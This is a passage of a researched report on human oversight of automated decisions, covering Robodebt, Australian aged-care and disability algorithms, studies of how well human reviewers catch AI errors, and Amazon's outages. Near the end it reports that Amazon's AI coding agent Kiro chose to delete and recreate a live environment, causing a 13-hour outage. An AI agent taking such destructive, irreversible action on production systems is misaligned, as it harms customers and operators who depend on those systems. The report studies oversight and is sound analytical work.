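She owes nothing, yet the government demands that she repay 90% of the $6,500 she received. In many cases the department also added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

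Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. But the method was least accurate for the people the department used it on, because people who claim unemployment benefits tend to have irregular earnings, which is often why they need the benefit.

### The work that staff stopped doing

Before Robodebt, the department also compared benefit records with tax records, but its staff followed up the mismatches by hand. A compliance officer could contact the recipient and, if necessary, require an employer to hand over payslips. For the woman in the example, one call to her old employer would have settled the matter.

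Under Robodebt, the department largely stopped asking employers for evidence and left recipients to find it. From 2016, much of the process moved online, and the department issued many debts without an officer examining the case. A mismatch, which officers had previously treated as a reason to investigate, was now enough to create a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

The scheme was a budget measure, and much of its purpose was to save staff time, which made reviews cheaper and allowed more of them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under a second version of the programme from early 2017, and 247,459 under a third from October 2018. The inquiry later found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, before about four in five of the reviews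 took place.

### Why an extra approval would not have cured it

The law generally based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight. A yearly average can't establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it couldn't show that a debt existed. The government also needed evidence of a debt before it demanded money, and a recipient's failure to reply was not evidence.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. Deanna Amato, a former benefit recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government conceded the case in November 2019. The court declared that the information behind the demand for repayment could not support it.

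An official's signature would not have made the $5,850 debt lawful. An official whose only job was to check the software would have found the division and the formula correct and approved the debt. Knight's and Merrill's reviewers made much the same mistake when they confirmed that trading controls worked as designed. Staff handled many of Robodebt's early cases by hand, and they used the same averages.

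Appeals exposed the problem, but a successful appeal cancelled only that recipient's debt. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit cases, ruled several times in 2017 that averages could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish his rulings, and the department kept raising debts in the same way without challenging them.

Officials also misled people who were in a position to question the scheme. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to Kate Chaney MP's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). One was a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services. She intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, during a 2017 investigation.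 The other, a former general manager at Human Services, misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing a cabinet submission. The Ombudsman was independent, unlike Knight's internal reviewers, but still depended on the agencies for information.

### The end of averaging

In November 2019 the department stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. This limited what counted as proof of a debt, and it probably did more to prevent false debts than a promise of human review would have. It also created work for people, because someone now had to obtain payslips or bank records before the department could claim the money.

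The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund $721 million collected on 470,000 debts. The following year, a court approved a class action settlement that added $112 million in compensation. In September 2026, parliament passed a law on payments from a later class action settlement, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

### What the Royal Commission asked for

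The Labor Party won the 2022 election after promising a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported in July 2023. She made 56 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them, some only in principle.

Two of them dealt directly with automated decision-making. In recommendation 17.1, Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under the recommendation, people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review. Agencies should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works. They should also make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

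In recommendation 17.2, Holmes asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body would look at technical matters as well as fairness, bias and ease of use.

These measures would help people appeal and let outsiders inspect a system, but neither recommendation called for a person to approve each decision beforehand. That was reasonable, because officials working by hand had used the same unlawful averages. Publishing the rules would have let any social security lawyer see what was wrong with them.

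The recommendation closest to a human review requirement, 11.3, covered only the markers that Centrelink can put on the files of vulnerable people, such as those who are ill or homeless, so that staff treat their cases differently. Some of these markers expired automatically. Holmes said the agency should end automatic expiry and require staff to contact the person before removing a marker.

The government accepted this recommendation too, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) lists it as "Ongoing". The update's summary of the government's response describes how staff record and use information about vulnerable people, but doesn't mention automatic expiry or contacting a person first.

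### What "implemented" meant

Progress looked fast at first. Less than a year after responding to the royal commission, the government announced that it had "fully implemented" 28 of the 56 recommendations, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*.

In the 2024 update, "implemented" can mean that the government did what it had said it would do, even if Holmes had asked for something different. She wanted each proposal sent to ministers to come with any legal advice on whether it needed new legislation. The government accepted this in principle but said that clear, short summaries would serve ministers better than full copies of the advice, and the update marks the recommendation "Implemented". Summaries may well be easier to use, but a minister who sees only a summary depends on the official who wrote it, and Robodebt reached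 cabinet after officials had given misleading information.

Agencies also seem to have counted recommendations differently. Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, had 26 to carry out. After a year, the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* announced that Services Australia had implemented 25, with 11 "now with an independent body for final assurance". The exception concerned the governance of data-matching with the tax office.

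The official update from about the same time lists several more of the agency's recommendations as "Ongoing", including those on vulnerability markers and on documenting which groups a compliance programme should leave out. Perhaps Services Australia counted its work as finished while the central department waited for the outside check. Either way, the announcement made the work seem closer to completion than the update did.

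Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 had not been completed by November 2024. The Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation on a legal framework that month and closed it in January 2025. Its August summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), describes the department as still "considering the development" of a framework.

In July 2026, three years after Holmes reported, the government said that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Two months later, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* said the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards. The article overlooks the July announcement, though the planned framework does not yet bind any agency.

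| Recommendation | Government's answer | Status in November 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent legal framework | Accepted; would consider legislation | Ongoing | Attorney-General developing a framework; no general law |
| Clear path to review | Accepted; would consider it within the framework | Ongoing | No general law; limited route for aged care planned for January 2027 |
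| Plain explanations and open algorithms | Accepted; would consider transparency within the framework | Ongoing | No general law; some information on the aged care algorithm published in October |
| Body to monitor and audit systems | Accepted; would consider a new or expanded body | Ongoing | No body with this general role; a private bill would give it to the Ombudsman |

Holmes had asked the government only to "consider" a framework and an audit body. It could therefore claim to have carried out both recommendations without passing a law or creating the body.

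Officials have somewhat changed how they write new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns agencies seeking legislation to allow automated decisions that Senate committees will ask whether the decisions involve discretion, and whether a system might inflexibly apply preset criteria to cases that need individual judgment. The committees will also ask whether the agency consulted the Attorney-General's Department. These questions may discourage badly designed new laws, but they don't apply to systems that agencies already run.

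### The evidence that staff had a role again

The government points to money, training and consultation. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* lists $22.1 million over four years to carry out the recommendations. It also lists $228 million for frontline services in 2023–24, on top of $1 billion in extra funding for Services Australia since October 2022. The government's formal response promised more training for officials and regular feedback from frontline staff.

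By November 2024, the government had marked two recommendations on listening to frontline staff as implemented. It was still working on providing more social workers and more face-to-face support.

The figures measure spending, and the two completed recommendations concern consultation. Neither shows how often an officer examines an automated decision before it takes effect, or how often the officer changes it. More staff can answer more calls and spend longer on difficult cases, and better feedback might expose the next bad scheme sooner, but an agency could consult its staff about a new system and still give them no power over its results.

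### Payments that software went on cancelling

Unemployment benefits provide the clearest test of whether a legal requirement for human judgment changes what software does. People who receive them must usually look for work, attend appointments and meet other conditions. A system called the Targeted Compliance Framework records failures to meet these conditions and applies penalties, which can include cancelling someone's payment.

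In 2022 parliament changed the law so that officials had discretion over certain cancellations and would consider a person's circumstances. Nobody changed the software to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the software had cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 without anyone exercising that discretion.

The law required a human judgment, but the review never began, so this was not a case of careful reviewers becoming careless. The cancellations continued for a year after the Royal Commission reported and for about eight months after ministers promised to put people back at the centre. A minister or auditor who checked only the legislation during those 27 months would have found the safeguard in place.

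The government suspended some penalties in 2024. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that some of the most severe penalties would resume in the last week of October 2026. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said it was making "necessary IT changes" and providing "improved guidance and training". Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

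The department's two measures address different parts of the failure. Training officials makes no difference unless the software stops and waits for them to decide. Once an official has a case to decide, both training and caseload matter.

### An override that the government removed

In aged care, people lost the power to override an algorithm's result. An assessor visits an older person and enters answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then determines the person's funding level, and another sets their priority for Support at Home, the programme that pays for help such as nursing and cleaning.

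Assessors could once override these results. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence from a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the May 2024 budget. The change took effect on 1 November 2025 with a new Aged Care Act. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and their written observations did not count.

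Officials knew about the issue before the launch. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email from 14 October 2025, marked highly important, with the subject line "Dot points on override".

The government had reasons for the change. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said that the earlier assessment process was "not fit for purpose" and that people had waited very long periods. The department described standard results as a way to share limited funds consistently. This argument is serious because, if assessors can raise someone's funding, two people with the same needs may get different amounts depending on who visits them, and families who argue well may do better than those who don't.

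Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that Rae also insisted the tool did not use artificial intelligence. That appears to be true, since Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes it as a rules-based algorithm. But Robodebt didn't need artificial intelligence either, only division. An older person whose circumstances don't fit the rules has the same problem whether or not the software applying them uses artificial intelligence.

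More than 1,000 people had asked for a review of their result by the time Brown reported. The Aged Care Guide lists outcomes for some of these requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of these 224 decisions. Another 215 people withdrew their requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

That is a high rate, but people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so it can't serve as an error rate for everyone. The figures also don't show whether reviewers corrected the answers in the tool or overrode its result. If an assessor entered the wrong mobility score, someone can correct it and run the tool again, but that doesn't help a person whose answers are all accurate and whose funding is still plainly inadequate.

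### What the Ombudsman found in aged care

The Ombudsman opened a formal investigation and published its findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not replace the tool's decision even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

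The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, more than three years after the Royal Commission made them. Without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about its classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was unclear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

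Accounts differ on how well the department tested the tool. The Aged Care Guide reported Senate hearing evidence that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the launch. The department told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used data from more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. Both could be true, because testing the questions is different from testing the final system. The Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

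The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or measure how often they were wrong, so the investigation can't show that assessors would make better decisions on average. The narrower case for an override is that any set of rules will produce some wrong results, and an assessor who sees one needs a lawful way to correct it. The department could record every override and look for assessors who use it too freely, which would partly address the concern about consistency.

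### A partial reversal

The Senate forced the government to act. Egan (2026) reported in July, in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, that Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had introduced a bill to restore the override and that the Senate had passed it over Labor's objections. The two main parties had switched positions since Robodebt, which Ruston's Liberal Party had run in government and Labor had condemned.

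Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the Senate could not make the bill law by itself. Rae promised a separate solution, to be ready after consultation over the winter. The opposition said that only legislation would guarantee human review.

The promised exception is narrow. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* says it would apply only to "outlier" cases, and Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says it would apply only to results that are "clearly incorrect". Both sources come from political opponents of the plan, but EconoTimes also describes the government's route, expected to open in January 2027, as one for exceptional circumstances.

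The Ombudsman recommended a law giving officials a broader power to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation.

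Even if the new route opens on time, assessors will have gone 14 months without the power to override a result. How much of that power the route restores will depend on who decides that a case is exceptional. An assessor who must persuade a distant official has less authority than one who can change the result and explain why. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

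The loss of the override counts as repeal rather than decay, because ministers chose consistency over individual judgment. Nobody suggests that assessors had become careless or had stopped using the override. It is unclear how often they had used it, and how often they were right when they did.

### Disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, is also moving toward automation. Healthed reported in August 2026 that the scheme was adopting computer-guided planning tools, which generate a budget after someone has assessed a person's needs. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, told the House that the government was also introducing automated tools to decide who was eligible.

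Critics fear that staff will have no power to change a budget the software produces, and that a tribunal will only be able to order another assessment, not set a different budget itself. That would make appeals weaker than in the Robodebt years, when the tribunal could set aside an individual debt. A second assessment can correct the first assessor's mistake, but it may produce the same budget if the formula is at fault.

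*Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed a bill on the scheme in August, amid official denials about automation. It is too early to judge how much freedom planners will keep in practice. The Medical Republic's September article quotes Ross Joyce, head of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, asking for a "meaningful right to human review". Whether the new system meets that standard will depend on whether the reviewer can change the budget.

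### The 2026 bill on automated decisions

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a private member's (non-government) bill to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. She told the House that automation was causing problems again "as the memory of Robodebt slowly fades from this place." She argued that the planned fix for aged care would do nothing to prevent the same problems in disability support or at Centrelink.

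The bill would apply to significant automated actions by federal agencies. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would:

- generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions
- require a risk assessment before an agency automates an action
- give affected people notice and a meaningful explanation
- require a human override for high-risk uses
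- create a public register of systems
- give the Ombudsman powers to review and audit them

For aged care, a requirement like this could have ruled out the design that took effect in November 2025, if the law classed the assessments as high-risk. For jobseekers, the audit power would probably matter more than the override, because parliament had already provided for discretion and the software did not apply it. An auditor who compared the software with the amended law could have found the gap without waiting for complaints.

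But the power to override a decision does not oblige anyone to look at a case, and advisers in Poland's job centres had that power too. The agencies would need to give staff enough time to look at cases, and the Ombudsman would need to examine both whether the power existed and how staff used it.

Chaney says that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to make decisions about them. Her survey drew on people in Curtin, her electorate in Western Australia, so it is weak evidence of national opinion. She also consulted legal experts. Patricia Sparrow, the head of the Council on the Ageing, supports the bill and said that people need access to "a real person with authority" to change a decision.

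The prospects of Chaney's automated decisions bill are poor unless the government adopts it or puts similar rules in its own framework. OPAX lists five other bills that she has sponsored since 2023. Parliament has removed four from its agenda and has not yet passed the fifth. In late November 2026 the automated decisions bill was still before the House, with no recorded progress since the day she introduced it.

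## What studies show about how well human reviewers catch errors

Chaney's bill would let Australian officials override software in high-risk cases, but that power helps only if officials can tell when the software is wrong. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people generally can't. Most studies measure how well people review at one point in time. Fewer follow the same reviewers for months or years, and those have mixed results.

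### Green's argument

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. By human oversight, Green means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so annual reviews of trading controls fall outside his argument. It runs roughly like this:

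1. Governments justify using fallible algorithms by having a person oversee individual decisions.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The policies therefore don't protect the public from the algorithms' errors.
4. They still make flawed systems look legitimate, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.
5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard.

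Green illustrates the shifting of blame with a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from facial recognition software. The police chief and the companies behind the software all blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The weakest premise is the general claim that people can't catch algorithms' errors. Green cites plenty of evidence for it, such as London police judging facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But he also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

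Someone correcting a transcript can often compare it with a recording or with what they remember saying. A judge looking at a defendant's risk score has nothing similar to compare it with, and may not learn for months whether the prediction was right. This difference probably matters, and the evidence better fits the narrower premise that people are poor at correcting predictions they can't check independently. That premise still covers many of the systems Green worries about, but not every kind of review.

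Part of his argument would hold even if reviewers were excellent. Accurate review can make it harder to object to a system that an agency should not be using at all. Robodebt had a version of this problem, since a reviewer who carefully checked the arithmetic would have approved an unlawful debt.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a justification for using it, with evidence that staff can oversee it effectively. Developers would test this in experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would use the system. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

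Experiments before launch could have exposed a review process that was bound to fail, but they can't show whether staff will still be paying attention three years later. Green therefore also wants agencies to keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, for instance by tracking overrides.

### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can measure review most directly by giving people wrong answers and counting how many they catch. In the radiology experiment mentioned earlier, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from the supposed AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

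| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The tool was simulated, and one in clinical use would probably make mistakes less often, which could make each one harder to notice.

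Doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients also missed most of the planted errors in a study by Biro and colleagues. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they caught between a quarter and a third of them and were about as likely to notice a missing fact as a wrong one.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, so they could partly tell good assessments from bad, but they missed more than half of the errors. They caught more of the false positives (51%) than the false negatives (40%).

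Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested what happens when people can adjust an algorithm's advice. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to use short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. The students could take estimates from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers told them the two sources were equally accurate on average.

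Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* reports that 66% of students preferred the algorithm when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones.

This supports Green's worry that human oversight can make people more willing to use an algorithm without improving its results. The students had only short profiles and no professional knowledge of the task, so a caseworker who can phone an applicant might do better.

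These experiments are evidence that review is weak, but they do not show it getting weaker, because the researchers did not follow reviewers over a long period.

### Rare errors and long sessions

Review can also get worse when errors become rare, because people miss a larger share of them, as described earlier. Adding reviewers doesn't always help. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), targets made up 10% of cases, and the average person missed more than half of the targets. Combining more people's judgments raised the group's miss rate.

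The arithmetic explains why. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 60% of errors and the majority decides. Three reviewers let an error through if at least two of them miss it:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

Adding reviewers may help or hurt, depending on whether each of them has a veto. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently and decide by majority vote, the group misses about 65%, which is worse than one reviewer working alone. With five reviewers, it misses about 68%. If any one of three reviewers can stop an action, however, an error gets through only when all three miss it, or 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the gain would be smaller. Vetoes also lead to more false alarms, because one mistaken objection is enough to block a harmless action.

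Attention may also fade during a shift. In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes, and laboratory studies have often found a similar decline. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies on the subject, but only four were of people doing their real jobs. Those four had mixed results. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline, and airport screeners who could work for up to an hour did as well as those who stopped after 20 minutes, but Norwegian radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers as a session went on.

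Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined the work of 360 experts in England's breast screening programme, who had read mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers the experts found did not fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman.

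The experts' average time per woman fell by about a quarter, from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. They also became more accurate, although faster review can be a sign of waning attention.

The result may not carry over to people who approve a machine's answers. These experts judged the images themselves and chose their own pace and breaks, and two of them independently read each woman's mammograms. The study also covers changes within a session, not over a career.

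### Reviewers followed for months and years

Some of the longest records come from medical alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of data from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Software reminded the clinicians about care such as vaccinations and warned them about drug interactions and allergies.

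The researchers tracked 46 clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders month by month and found no pattern of decline. Across all reminders, the median clinician accepted 18.6% in 2010 and 18.6% in the first half of 2013. For the drug warnings, the median was 0.0% in every year, so it could not fall further. The steady response to reminders, however, is a clear case of review that was weak but did not get worse over time.

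The number of alerts mattered more than how long clinicians had been seeing them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and they accepted fewer when a larger share were repeats for the same patient. These are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that cutting alerts would raise acceptance.

Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result. Doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Perhaps a decline is easier to see when people respond often at first.

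Alerts are only indirect evidence of how well human reviewers catch errors, because the software is checking the person, as Citigroup's pop-up did. A clinician may also be right to dismiss a warning.

The 400 GitHub reviewers described earlier, who repeatedly checked code from AI agents, were doing work closer to the kind of review that regulators have in mind. Over time they approved more, commented less, and asked for changes less often, in 5.6% of their latest reviews compared with 11.2% of their earliest. Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date. Approval rose with the number of AI changes a person had already reviewed, and the date made little difference. Better code alone would not easily explain that, since updates to the agents reached new and experienced reviewers at the same time. However, 28% of the reviewers became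 less approving.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied 10,104 comments from the same group and found no significant decline in how varied, informative, technically specific or constructive they were. The average comment had 17.6 words in people's earliest reviews and 17.5 in their latest. Reviewers did comment less often, so they may have approved more changes with little scrutiny while reading the rest as carefully as before. A manager who judged them by the quality of their written comments would not have noticed a problem.

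He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 proposed code changes:

| Share of code changes with | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
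| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer did as much careful review as before, commenting on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have been able to do only a fixed amount of careful review, so the average change got less scrutiny as the volume of code grew.

Some of the shift was also deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval in place of human review.

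He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human reviewers may have been catching few serious defects in the changes they no longer checked, or AI reviewers may have caught them instead. But these measures don't cover outages or code that becomes harder to maintain, so they can't rule out slower or rarer damage.

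In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants checked less when the stakes seemed low or time was short. One participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less can be a sensible way to spend limited attention, but it is less sensible when people don't choose to do it. Another participant said that on busy days they might not even notice they had stopped paying attention.

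### What helps reviewers

Seeded tests have some of the best experimental support. The fake weapons in airport X-ray images measure screeners' performance, but they also make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback they would almost never get from real bombs, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students searching for letters on a screen. In one experiment, the students found 75.6% of the rare targets when the researchers planted extra ones, and 68.0% when they did not. As noted earlier, planting one kind of target does not help people find very different kinds. But in another experiment, a kind that made up only a fifth of the planted targets still became easier to find. A bank or software company that plants errors should therefore vary them, even if some kinds appear only occasionally.

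Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to planted targets making real ones seem more common. They typically added 50 planted cases to 150 or 250 real ones, which gave reviewers at least 20% more work. Fifty errors planted among 10,000 cases, as in the example at the start, could be enough to measure a reviewer's catch rate but would probably be too few to keep the reviewer expecting errors.

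The experiments were also short, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts once people are used to the tests. Airports have used projected threats for years, yet Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which baggage screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes a consultant, Leigh Coney, who recommends that banks plant errors in AI output, but the article gives no results from a bank that has tried this.

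Simpler fixes have done worse. Becker and colleagues list earlier experiments that made people wait before answering or showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Neither method removed the tendency to miss rare targets. Making reviewers pause before they can click "approve" may therefore achieve little.

Better displays can make reviewers overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. People who used a standard list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

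Reducing the number of cases might help the many reviewers who say they are overwhelmed. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of doctors admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The removed alerts evidently had little effect, so removing them was probably worthwhile, but the result doesn't show that doctors used the freed attention to respond better to the remaining alerts.

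Choosing the right cases for people to review may matter more than giving them fewer cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that sent people the 122 test questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so the system did pick out cases that needed a person. The most effective kind of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The help mostly passed on the model's correct answers and did little where human reviewers were most needed.

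Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions with an algorithm when they committed to an answer before seeing the algorithm's. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning often made people trust it more, even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Independent judgment takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task instead of glancing at a finished answer. It works only if the reviewer could do the task without the machine. An organisation could limit the extra work by using independent judgment for high-stakes cases and a random sample of the rest. It could also use the sample to measure how often the person and the machine disagree, which an approval rate can't reveal when reviewers have seen the machine's answer first.

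## Amazon's extra code reviews after its 2025 and 2026 outages

Amazon twice added human review of software changes after outages in which its own AI tools played some part. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an outage in December 2025. In March 2026, its retail business reportedly began requiring two reviewers for each change to about 335 critical systems for 90 days. That period ended in June, and Amazon has not said publicly what happened next.

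### The December outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows cloud customers what they are spending, was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro opted to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the tool ran.

Amazon blamed the outage on user error in a statement early in 2026. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about it.

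These accounts are compatible. The permissions allowed the agent to delete a live system, and the agent chose to do so. An engineer with the same permissions could have done it too, but most would hesitate first.

Amazon's new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The statement does not specify whether a colleague approves an engineer's access once or each time the engineer uses it. If approval is given only once, the colleague does not see the commands that an agent later runs with that access. Amazon has not published how often reviewers refuse access.

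The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident linked to an AI coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper also quoted Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an effect on an internal service.

### Two retail outages in March

Amazon's shopping site had several outages within about a week in early March 2026. Business Insider, which obtained internal documents, reported that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in one outage and about 6.3 million in a later one. Only the smaller outage was linked to an AI tool, which NDTV identifies as Amazon's coding assistant Q.

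The larger outage appears to be the one the Financial Times described, in which Amazon's site and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment".

In a second statement, published that month, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that account. The outdated wiki contributed, as did systems that, according to Amazon, let the mistake spread too far, but the engineer got the bad advice from the AI tool.

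A rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied to this error, because a person made the change. A reviewer might not have known where the idea came from, and one who looked up the same wiki page might have agreed with the change. Amazon said it had since updated its internal guidance, which removes the source of this mistake.

A broader rule for all AI-assisted changes would also have had limited reach. By Business Insider's figures, the outage with no known AI link accounted for about 98% of the orders lost in the two incidents. Some of those customers presumably ordered later, so the number of lost sales was probably smaller.

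### Two reviewers for 90 days

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's technology, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He asked them to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March to look more closely at the causes.

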